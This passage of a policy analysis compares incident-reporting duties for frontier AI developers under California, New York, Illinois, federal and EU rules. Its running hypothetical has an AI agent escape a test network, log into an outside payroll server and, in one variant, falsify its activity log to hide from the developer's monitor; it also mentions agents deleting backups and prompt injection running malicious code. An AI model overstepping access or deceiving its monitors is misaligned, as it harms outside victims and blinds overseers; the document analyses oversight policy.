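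The report can be very short. It must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a brief plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The last item confirms that SB 53 covers models a developer has never released. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to. It never has to explain the root cause, whereas signatories of the EU's Code must do so in their final report.

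Members of the public can report incidents too. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal where both they and developers can file reports confidentially. Public reports could be useful when the victim notices an incident before the developer does. Cal OES must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review those from the public.

Large frontier developers also use the portal to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. A summary might describe a control incident that the reporting duty doesn't cover, such as an agent escaping a test network, but only if the developer had assessed what the escape implied. It could also arrive months after the event.

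California's public records law does not apply to incident reports filed with Cal OES. Cal OES and the attorney general may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The act contains no safe harbour. The attorney general can receive a report from Cal OES and is the only official who can sue the developer under the act.

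The exemption covers reports submitted to Cal OES but does not mention the 24-hour notice, which may go to a police force instead. SB 53 itself therefore gives the most urgent disclosures the least protection, although other exemptions might cover them.

A large frontier developer that fails to report can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of any such company's revenue. The maximum fine in the EU is at least €15 million.

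### How New York's law differs

New York gives developers 72 hours to report, instead of California's 15 days. The clock starts when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns facts that would support a reasonable belief that one has occurred. The act joins the two with "or" and has no rule for which one governs. Presumably the earlier one does, since a developer could otherwise postpone its deadline by putting off the determination.

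The act's history supports that reading. According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Hochul had proposed a 15-day deadline and a duty to report only incidents that had definitely occurred, but legislators held out for the shorter deadline and the reasonable-belief trigger.

Under the reasonable-belief test, the deadline runs from when the developer learns the relevant facts, so a company that learned them on Monday can't start counting on Friday because its lawyers took until then to analyze them. An alert that nobody reads may not be enough to start the deadline period, since the company must actually have learned the facts.

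New York's 24-hour rule for imminent danger matches California's, as do the required contents of the report. Developers send reports to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office may share reports with any other governmental entity and must consider sending them to the attorney general. The reports are exempt from New York's public records law, including copies that the office has sent elsewhere. A federal agency that received a copy would apply federal disclosure law instead.

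Unlike SB 53, New York's act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. That covers a popular chatbot but probably not an unreleased research model that a company trains and tests entirely in California, unless an agent running on the model gets into a server in New York and is then "operating" there. In that case, the duty to report could depend on where the victim's servers are, as with the EU's approach to escaped models. Universities in the state are exempt for academic research, as is Empire AI, a research consortium.

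A large frontier developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and the act gives private parties no right to sue over a violation.

Large frontier developers must also register with the new office and share the cost of running it. A developer that fails to register can owe $1,000 a day until it does. The office will publish the names of registered developers, so the public can see which companies accept that they are covered. California has no such register.

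### The same incident under both laws

Suppose that the payroll incident happens in March 2027, when both laws are in force, and that the model is available in New York. The agent logs in on 2 March, and an engineer finds the login in a transcript on 24 March. Small changes to these facts would change the developer's duties.

| What happened | Limb met | Due in California | Due in New York |
|---|---|---|---|
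| The agent logs in to the payroll server, harms nobody and hides nothing | None | No report | No report |
| The agent also falsifies its activity log to hide the login from the developer's monitor, and the engineer sees this on 24 March | Deception, if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 8 April | 27 March |
| The server belongs to a clinic and crashes during the login, and a patient who gets the wrong dose is injured. The clinic tells the developer on 30 March | Loss of control causing bodily injury | 14 April | 2 April |

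In the clinic case, the developer knows on 24 March that its agent entered a stranger's server, but it has no reason to think that anyone is hurt. The clinic's call on 30 March gives it that reason, so New York's 72 hours start then. They would not restart if the developer's lawyers formally classified the incident on 9 April.

In California, 30 March is also the most sensible date of discovery. But a developer could argue that it didn't discover a critical safety incident until it confirmed that the login caused the crash. If it confirmed this on 9 April, its report would be due on 24 April, 53 days after the injury. New York's report would be due on 2 April, 31 days after the injury, because the reporting period would begin 28 days after the injury.

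If the clinic had also said on 30 March that a second patient was still in danger from the crash, both states would have required a warning to a suitable authority by 31 March.

### Illinois

Illinois is the only other state that has enacted this kind of reporting duty. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, counts three states with such laws. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Developers must report critical safety incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). Some incidents must be reported within 24 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic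 risks*.

An attorney general who receives every report directly learns of incidents earlier than the attorneys general of California and New York, where another office decides whether to pass a report on.

Law firms describe the Illinois act's start date differently. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) says the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 but many of its substantive obligations begin in 2028. WSGR Data Advisor (2026) says most provisions start on 1 January 2027, while the rules on safety frameworks and independent audits start separately. Incident reporting therefore probably starts in January 2027.

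A developer covered by all three laws would have four offices to notify of incidents and two different deadlines. In July, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) called the laws "essentially a national framework", which is only partly true for incident reports.

### Federal standards and federal pre-emption

California and New York both let developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's own reporting rules, once the state office has designated that standard by regulation. The office can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that is meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk and sets requirements for reporting critical safety incidents that are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter. The federal standard does not have to require reports to the state.

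A developer that wants to use this route declares that to the state office. After that, it complies with the state's rule to the extent that it complies with the federal one, and breaking the federal rule violates state law. This could make a voluntary federal guide binding for any developer that opts in. The guide that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October 2026 would qualify only if it set reporting requirements as demanding as the states'.

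In New York, a developer that uses a federal standard must send the state office a copy of each report when it sends the original to the federal authority. California's SB 53 doesn't require copies, so Cal OES might not learn of an incident unless the federal agency told it. California's annual summary could then omit the incidents of every developer that uses a federal standard.

Neither state appears to have designated a standard yet. New York's power to do so begins only when the act takes effect in January.

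Congress could also override the state laws altogether, which lawyers call pre-emption. Shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at blocking state AI laws, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says that the federal government has actively opposed state regulation of frontier AI. But an executive order cannot override a state statute. That takes an act of Congress, a federal regulation that Congress has authorised, or a court ruling against the state. None of these appears to have displaced the reporting duties by late November 2026, and all three states' laws remain on the books.

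When a state designates a federal standard, someone still receives a report. Pre-emption, by contrast, would end the reporting duties if Congress barred states from requiring reports and put nothing in their place.

SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a frontier developer. If a defence contract forbade the developer to disclose an incident, the developer might not have to report it to California. New York's act has no equivalent clause.

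### What the states have built so far

California's portal is running, but the state does not seem to have published how many reports it has received. Its first annual summary is due from 1 January 2027 and will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. If the narrow definition has produced two or three reports, Cal OES may find it hard to publish anything useful without identifying the developers. New York's first summary is due a year later.

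*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that early decisions about how to sort and prioritise incident information will shape California's management of these risks for years. It describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose how they work, and the state checks their claims. It also says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. A law that misses most control incidents does poorly by that standard, because those incidents are much of the evidence the state would want.

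One contributor has since joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI.

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). The resulting recommendations, released on 18 November, include expanded incident reporting, safety standards set by the state, and a power to order a dangerous model shut down in an emergency, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

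The announcement refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside platforms. Under the current definition of a critical safety incident, a developer would have had to report such an escape only if someone was hurt, the damage was enormous, or the model had deceived its developer in a sufficiently dangerous way. The recommendations are not law, and California's legislature would have to change the definition. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" every year, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

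New York is still setting up oversight and enforcement of its RAISE Act. In September, Governor Hochul announced the first full-time hire at the state's new AI oversight office (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened its registration portal on 10 November, according to Bot Mutiny. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*).

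The office will start with few staff, but unlike Cal OES under SB 53, it can write rules to implement the act and consider additional reporting requirements, including information that developers must supply after a critical safety incident. It could use this power to ask for root causes. It is less certain that it could also demand reports of escapes that hurt nobody, since a developer would object that an office cannot broaden a definition the legislature wrote. DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rules yet, so there are no public comments to show how developers would respond.

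The states have also not settled how to share reports with one another. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests using an existing platform for financial regulators, which could give states a secure channel for confidential reports. New York is well placed to try this because its AI office is part of a financial regulator.

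## What have developers been asked, or promised, to report without a statute?

No US federal statute deals specifically with dangerous behaviour by AI models. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that a developer that sees something alarming in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it unless it also involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under a rule for the industry concerned. Federal officials have responded with requests, some worded like orders. Developers have also made their own promises, most of them before the incidents of 2026.

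### Bills in Congress

At least one federal bill would require AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, and its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to Merken and Scarcella. Because an attempt would be enough, the duty would apply much earlier than those in California and New York, which mostly require an injury. The bill might still not cover the payroll login, because the agent used a gateway that somebody had left open and was not obviously trying to evade anyone.

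Senators are also considering a "duty of care" that would require AI companies to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm. One version would let the commerce secretary seek evidence of those steps. That evidence might reveal past incidents, but only after the government asked for it. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that another bill would create a federal body to investigate hacks carried out by AI. That body would still depend on somebody reporting the hacks.

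Earlier proposals were less demanding. In 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a public database to which companies could have voluntarily reported AI security and safety incidents. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to give information to a federal testing programme on request. Congress does not appear to have passed any of these bills. Pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

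### What the administration has asked for

In September 2026, the White House and several AI companies agreed to a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes it as a voluntary document that points towards self-regulation. Londono, who writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers it in many ways a positive step but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

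Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that President Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The administration could cite that obligation against a company that stays silent, but no court would enforce it. Coverage by the same outlet indicates that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. If so, even the moral obligation doesn't cover several of the largest developers.

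In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had just created, made a much blunter request. It told AI companies to report any instances of rogue behaviour and remediate them immediately, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force was responding to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders added that "delayed notification" and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated".

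The demand leaves out most of what a reporting duty needs. "Rogue behaviour" has no settled definition, and "any instances" could mean a great many. Johnson reports that some researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer. The payroll login would surely count, and an agent opening one file it was told to leave alone might too. The demand also does not specify when a notification becomes "delayed", or whether the delay is measured from when the agent acts or when the developer finds out.

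The task force was also asking for reports before it had a system to receive them. Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence and one of the task force's vice chairs, is responsible for that system. Stan reports that it should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other issues.

That list differs from the October demand. A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to ignore its safeguards, so the model is following somebody's instructions and the event is not a control incident. Jailbreaks of popular chatbots are also too common for reporting them all to be useful. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment without breaking into anything is a control incident, but it fits only under "other issues". If Michael builds the system around the named categories, it will be better at collecting attacks on AI systems than the kind of behaviour that prompted the demand.

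The task force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. That started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The task force also agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects, one of which is "model control and accountability". According to the White House account that Stan relays, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

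### Was the October demand binding?

The directive immediately raised questions, and Gold calls it a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over the developers. The case for treating it as binding rests mainly on its tone and on who issued it. The officials addressed every AI company in commanding language, and between them they had access to powers that could badly hurt a company.

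The legal case for a binding duty is weak, because a presidential task force cannot impose duties on private companies merely by announcing them. An agency needs authority from Congress, and to make a general rule it normally has to publish a proposal and take comments. A month earlier, Merken and Scarcella had found no general federal system for reporting dangerous AI behaviour, and the task force did not propose one at its meeting. That same week, three federal agencies issued guidance on the same kind of incident and described the guidance as voluntary.

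The demand is better read as a request backed by a threat. A developer that ignored it would not break any reporting law, but would have to guess how the administration might respond.

In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law giving the president powers over industry for national defence, to make developers report on their largest training runs, the security of their model weights and the results of their safety tests. The order did not set up a system for incident reports, and Trump revoked it in January 2025. A later administration could try to use the act to require incident reports, although Congress has to renew many of the act's powers periodically and a developer might argue that the act was never meant for this.

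### The reporting steps in the federal guidance

The guide that NIST, the NSA and CISA issued in October is the most detailed of the federal requests. It sets out ten practices for companies that train or evaluate highly capable agents, and the last three concern reporting: "Coordinate with Affected Parties", "Notify Government" and "Share Information Publicly". The California and New York laws have no equivalent to the first of these three, since they require developers to report to public authorities but not to tell the victim.

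The order of the steps matters. In the payroll case, a government agency could ask whether other developers had the same faulty gateway, and a public account would let those developers check for themselves. But publishing it before the payroll company had changed its default password would invite attacks, so developers should sometimes delay publication.

Elsewhere in the guide, NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to prepare for these steps by rehearsing their reporting measures in drills and creating channels through which outsiders can report control incidents to them. Such a channel could have shortened the payroll case by weeks if the payroll company had noticed the strange login first. The company would also have needed to know whose agent had logged in, which a network address may not reveal.

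It is less clear whether a given incident calls for all three steps. The agencies note that some practices may apply only to incidents of a certain severity, but they leave severity scores to future work and advise each developer to set its own in the meantime, along with its own indicators and criteria. Two developers could therefore follow the guide and still score the payroll login differently. One could score it as minor because nobody was hurt, and conclude that the government doesn't need to know, while the other could score it as serious because an agent left a sealed network and used a stranger's password.

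Responsibility for reporting is also unsettled. In November, NIST listed incident information sharing as future work, along with the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. If a customer runs the agent and the developer only supplies the model, it isn't obvious which of them should call the payroll company, and each might reasonably assume the other had.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The guidance puts affected parties first among its reporting steps, but its advice gives victims no right to be notified. A developer that ignores this advice, or a deadline in any voluntary document, breaks no federal rule by doing so.

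The guide could also help only with incidents that developers notice. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there are too many records for people to read. The agencies caution against this reliance. Their advice to bring in independent auditors, which Johnson describes, might help reporting as much as the three reporting steps, because an auditor could find escapes that the developer's monitor missed.

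### What could make a request bite

Emil Michael has vowed to use a range of executive tools, including export controls, if AI companies do not cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Export controls are rules on supplying sensitive technology to foreigners. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence before supplying such technology, and can impose that requirement by letter on a single company without first proposing a public rule. The controls can also cover giving technology to foreign nationals inside the United States, which matters to developers that employ many of them.

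A licensing requirement could cost a frontier developer far more than California's maximum penalty of $1 million. Such a requirement is also hard to challenge, because Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual court review. So developers have good reason to take the threat seriously even if the demand behind it has no legal force.

Export controls are still a poor tool for enforcing reports. Everyone involved knows that cutting off a company's foreign customers because it took nine days to mention the payroll login would be far out of proportion, so the threat is most believable after a grave incident that the company has hidden. A developer might bet that nothing would happen if it failed to report small incidents, which are much more numerous and from which people could learn the most. Michael would also need the Commerce Department to act, since the Defense Department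 doesn't run export controls. And the controls must serve national security or foreign policy, so using them purely to punish a late report would be questionable.

The federal government can also put a reporting clause in its contracts, and a company that wants the business has to accept it. A contractor that breaks the clause can lose the contract or, in serious cases, its eligibility for others. If it knowingly lies about complying in order to get paid, it may owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act.

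*Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* (Starks, 2026) describes upcoming rules that show how such a clause works. Federal contractors that handle controlled unclassified information (sensitive government data that isn't secret) will have to report breaches within 72 hours. Defence contractors already have a similar duty. Unlike the task force's demand, these rules specify a trigger and a deadline. But the trigger is harm to the government's data. If a developer's agent enters the systems of a payroll company that holds no such data, the developer would not have to report it under these rules, even if it has large federal contracts.

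The government could draft a clause about control incidents instead. It would cover only developers that sell to the government, and perhaps only the models they sell. The clause would have to mention unreleased research models explicitly, because developers are often testing these when an agent escapes.

Prosecutors and consumer protection officials also have some leverage. Merken and Scarcella note that if an AI system did something criminal, the Justice Department could argue that its developer had knowingly or recklessly allowed it. A developer that had seen the same fault three times and told nobody would find it harder to deny recklessness. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also order companies to file special reports about their business, and in 2025 it used that power to question several developers about companion chatbots. Such an order is binding, unlike the October demand,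 but it generally produces answers to a list of questions and is too slow to give early warning of an incident.

### What developers have promised

The large developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will handle severe risks from their models. These frameworks mostly concern models' capabilities and are much vaguer about things a model has actually done, which are the subject of incident reports.

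The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in May 2025, since replaced, promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than the company's ordinary standard. The promise was definite and its trigger fairly clear, but the trigger was a finding about the model's abilities. It could therefore be met when nothing had gone wrong, and an agent that broke into a payroll server would not meet it if Anthropic already knew how capable the model was.

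In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind promises only to "aim to share information with appropriate government authorities". This applies if a model reaches a dangerous level of ability and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and if sharing would help the development of safe AI. Google DeepMind decides whether the risk is unmitigated, which authority is appropriate and whether sharing would help.

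xAI came closest to promising an incident report. Its Risk Management Framework of August 2025 covers an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event, including loss of control, and says that xAI would "immediately notify and cooperate with relevant law enforcement agencies". This has a trigger, a recipient and a time. Unfortunately, it appears in a list of steps that xAI would "potentially" take. It also looks forward to a harm that the company might still prevent, so it wouldn't cover an agent that had come and gone three weeks before anyone noticed.

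OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 deal mainly with measuring a model's dangerous abilities and deciding whether it is safe enough to develop further or release. Neither focuses on reporting particular incidents to an authority.

Developers also share information with one another. In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement on sharing three kinds of information: vulnerabilities in frontier models, threats of unauthorised access to the models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as autonomy or skill at cyberattacks. The Forum has tested this sharing among Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving their safeguards, evaluations or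 incident response plans.

This could work well for one part of the payroll case. If the developer told its peers that agents were finding a particular fault in test gateways, the peers could fix their own gateways within days. The Forum reports that the first year of sharing led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but it gives no examples, and an outsider would find the claim hard to check. The agreement doesn't help the payroll company, which isn't a member. Governments don't yet receive the information either, since the Forum is still exploring how to share with them.

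The Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part exposes them to reporting duties. This can happen unintentionally. If a member recognises another member's agent in its own records and says so, the agent's developer may then know enough to start New York's 72-hour reporting period, provided the event is serious enough for that law. A developer that wants to avoid the deadline therefore has some reason to avoid receiving such information.

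Two international promises are older and looser. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to be open about how they assess and manage severe risks, and to share details unsuitable for publication with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". Because they promised only to explain their process, a company could keep the promise without ever reporting an incident.

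The G7 countries' code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, published in October 2023, asks organisations to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents". In February 2025 the OECD launched a system through which companies can publish reports on how they follow the code, including how they manage incidents. Companies write these reports by answering a questionnaire about their practices from time to time, and they can describe their procedure for handling incidents without disclosing whether they have used it.

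| Promise | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 policy | A model needs stronger protections than the ordinary standard | A US government entity | None |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 framework | A dangerous ability with an unmitigated, material risk to public safety | "Appropriate" authorities | None |
| xAI, August 2025 framework | An imminent threat of a significantly harmful event | Law enforcement | "Immediately", but as a potential step |
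| Frontier Model Forum agreement | None, because sharing is continuous | Other member companies | None |
| Seoul commitments | None for incidents | The public, home governments and other trusted actors | None |
| G7 code of conduct | "Incidents", without a definition | Industry, governments, civil society and academia | None |

The payroll login would not clearly trigger any of these. The EU's Code of Practice is the only voluntary document whose signatories agree to report defined events to a named recipient within a set number of days. It is that precise because regulators needed a way to apply a statute.

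### When a promise becomes enforceable

California's SB 53 turns some of these promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. If it doesn't follow that framework, it faces the same penalty as for failing to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act will take much the same approach.

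In principle, promises in developers' frameworks could fill much of the gap left by the states' narrow definitions. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to tell Cal OES within five days whenever an agent enters an outsider's computer without permission. SB 53's reporting rule doesn't cover the payroll login, but a developer that made this promise and didn't report the login would have failed to comply with its framework, which is itself a violation.

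No developer has to promise more than the statute requires, and the law discourages it from doing so because it can be fined for breaking the extra promise. If a company promises only to share information "as appropriate," the attorney general would find it hard to prove a violation. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Enforcement may therefore make companies keep their promises but also lead them to promise less.

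Whether SB 53 requires a developer to keep a promise also depends on which document contains it. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. SB 53 presumably does not require the company to keep a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy. The act does forbid materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear, but it excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that meant its promise and later failed to keep it might well be excused.

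Consumer law does not depend on a framework. Merken and Scarcella point out that the FTC can act against deceptive business practices, which could include hiding known dangers or making inaccurate claims about safeguards. The FTC has often treated a broken privacy promise as deception. For a safety promise, it would have to show that the statement was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. "We tell customers within 72 hours if our agents expose their data" would probably qualify if broken. A promise to brief a government agency is a harder case, since few people choose a chatbot because of whom its developer would notify if a model escaped.

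The first penalty may also be mild, because the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement and instead obtains an order against repeating it. Breaking such an order is expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over its handling of users' privacy. State attorneys general enforce similar consumer laws, and some can seek penalties for a first violation.

A customer whose contract promises notice of security incidents may have a simpler option, because it can sue for breach. The payroll company has no such contract because it never bought anything from the developer, and it may not know who the developer is.

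## When do cybersecurity, privacy and securities rules cover what a model does?

Cybersecurity, privacy and securities laws apply to AI developers as they do to other companies, and some set deadlines as short as a day. But most require the organisation whose data or systems were affected to report. A frontier developer therefore usually doesn't have to report when its agent breaks into someone else's network, though it often has to report a break-in to its own.

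| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Clock | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | Medium-sized and larger companies of listed types | An incident with a significant impact on the company's services | 24 hours and 72 hours from awareness, then a final report a month later | National cybersecurity team or authority |
| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | An actively exploited vulnerability in the product, or a severe incident affecting its security | 24 hours and 72 hours from awareness, then a final report | National cybersecurity team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA |
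| General Data Protection Regulation, GDPR (EU) | The company that decides why and how to use the personal data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours from awareness | Data protection authority |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule (US) | Public companies | A cybersecurity incident that is material to investors | Four business days from the finding of materiality | The public |
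| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, CIRCIA (US, duties not yet in force) | Larger companies in critical sectors, and some smaller ones | A substantial cyber incident that the company experiences | 72 hours from reasonable belief | CISA |
| State breach laws (US) | Companies that hold personal information | Exposure of listed kinds of personal information | Varies by state | The people affected, and sometimes a regulator |

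### European cybersecurity law

The European Union adopted NIS2, its main cybersecurity law, in 2022. The directive applies to companies that provide services in the EU and are of a type listed in its annexes, such as electricity suppliers, healthcare providers and banks. The annexes don't list AI developers, but a developer may also run a type of business that they do list.

The most likely category is cloud computing, which NIS2 defines as on-demand remote access to a "scalable and elastic pool of shareable computing resources". Selling access to a model over the internet plausibly fits, since the directive's recitals include software as a service in cloud computing. A chatbot that searches the web might also count as an online search engine. NIS2 also covers research organisations if their primary goal is applied research for commercial use, but this category suits a laboratory that has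 not yet released a product more than a company with millions of subscribers.

Member states apply the directive through their own laws, which were due by October 2024. A month later, 23 states were still late, according to the law firm Kennedys' *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*. How an authority classifies a developer may therefore depend on the country.

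Under NIS2, an incident is any event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or of online services, whether or not an attacker caused it. Companies must report an incident if it is significant, meaning that it has caused or is capable of causing severe disruption or financial loss for the company, or considerable damage to other people. A developer may therefore have to report an outage if its own agent deletes a production database and its paid service goes down for a day.

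A regulator would have to read the duty more broadly than its wording suggests to make the developer report the payroll login. Although the duty refers to other people, it covers incidents with a significant impact on the reporting company's own services, and the login did not affect the developer's services.

A company that must report sends an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, stating whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act and whether the effects could cross borders. Within 72 hours of becoming aware, it adds a first assessment of severity and impact, with any technical traces of the intrusion. A final report a month after that covers the likely root cause. The national team should answer the early warning within 24 hours where possible and offer advice if the company asks. Under NIS2, the "mere act of notification" does not increase the company's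 liability.

The Cyber Resilience Act, whose reporting duties began in September 2026, covers products, not services. It defines a product as software or hardware that connects to a device or a network. A coding agent that customers install on their own computers is fairly clearly a product, and the model behind it can count as part of that product if the agent cannot work without it. A chatbot used only in a web browser is generally a service and falls outside the act, although the same company's phone app is probably covered. It is less clear whether the act covers open-weight models, because it largely exempts free and open-source software that a company does not make money from, and it defines software as computer code, which may or may not include a file of model weights.

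Under the act, a vulnerability is "actively exploited" only if a malicious actor has used it, but an incident can be severe without one. According to Kennedys, an incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect sensitive or important data or functions. If a customer asks a coding agent to tidy up a folder and it deletes the company's backups, the developer could have 24 hours to send an early warning, even though this is really a control incident. The developer might object that the act concerns security and that the deletion was an ordinary bug, but that argument is risky because the definition is so broad.

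The act also covers many attacks that the US agencies exclude from their definition of a control incident. If a prompt injection makes a coding agent run malicious code on the customer's computer, the developer must report either an exploited vulnerability or a severe incident. But the act applies only to products on the market, so it doesn't cover an unreleased model that escapes from an internal test. Such a model causes difficulty under the AI Act for much the same reason.

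### Personal data

The GDPR divides companies into controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. A controller must notify its data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, and must explain any delay beyond that. The controller must also tell the people affected if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. A processor must tell the controller about a breach without undue delay, but has no duty to notify the authority.

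A frontier developer is usually the controller for people who use its chatbot directly and the processor for businesses that send their customers' data to its models. The GDPR covers accidental disclosure as well as theft, so a model's behaviour can trigger the duty to notify. If an agent with access to users' conversations posts some of those conversations on a public website, the developer has to notify the authority about its own users and tell its business customers about theirs.

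In the payroll case, the developer is neither the controller nor the processor of the files on the server. The payroll company is probably a processor, because it handles employees' data for their employers. If a file name reveals that a named person is on sick leave, the payroll company must tell the employer, which decides whether it must notify the data protection authority. A payroll company with 400 customers could have to contact all of them about a single login.

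Merken and Scarcella note that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on breach notices, but that all 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. These laws typically cover a name combined with information such as a Social Security number or bank details, so exposing a list of file names would rarely trigger them. Since January 2026, California has required companies to notify its residents within 30 days.

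State laws differ on whether an intruder must acquire the information for a breach to occur or only gain access to it. An AI agent makes that distinction hard to apply, because a model can't read a file without taking in its text. If a developer runs the model on its own servers and keeps transcripts, it stores the text of any file the agent reads. A payroll company that knew this might have to treat reading as acquisition, but it would know only if the developer told it.

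### Critical infrastructure in the United States

Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but its reporting duties begin only on the dates that CISA sets in a final rule. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline for that rule and sent it to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. The review was still pending on 10 November (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

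The final text is not public, and it is unclear how far CISA changed its 2024 proposal in response to comments (Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, 2026). The proposal covered companies in 16 critical sectors that are too large to count as small businesses or that meet other listed criteria (Cleary Gottlieb, 2024). Information technology is one of those sectors, and the size threshold for software publishers is $47 million in revenue (Venable, 2024). The large frontier developers would easily exceed that. A smaller developer could still be covered if it knowingly supplied software to the federal government (King & Spalding, *Department of Homeland Security Proposes Rule for Reporting of Cyber Incidents*).

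CIRCIA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires a company that "experiences" a substantial cyber incident to report it within 72 hours. According to King & Spalding's summary of the proposed rule, two of the triggers are a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the company's own network, and a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operational systems. If a developer's agent breaks into someone else's network, the developer has experienced neither. The definitions in the U.S. Code also exclude events that endanger a system imminently but not actually, so CIRCIA will not require reports of near misses.

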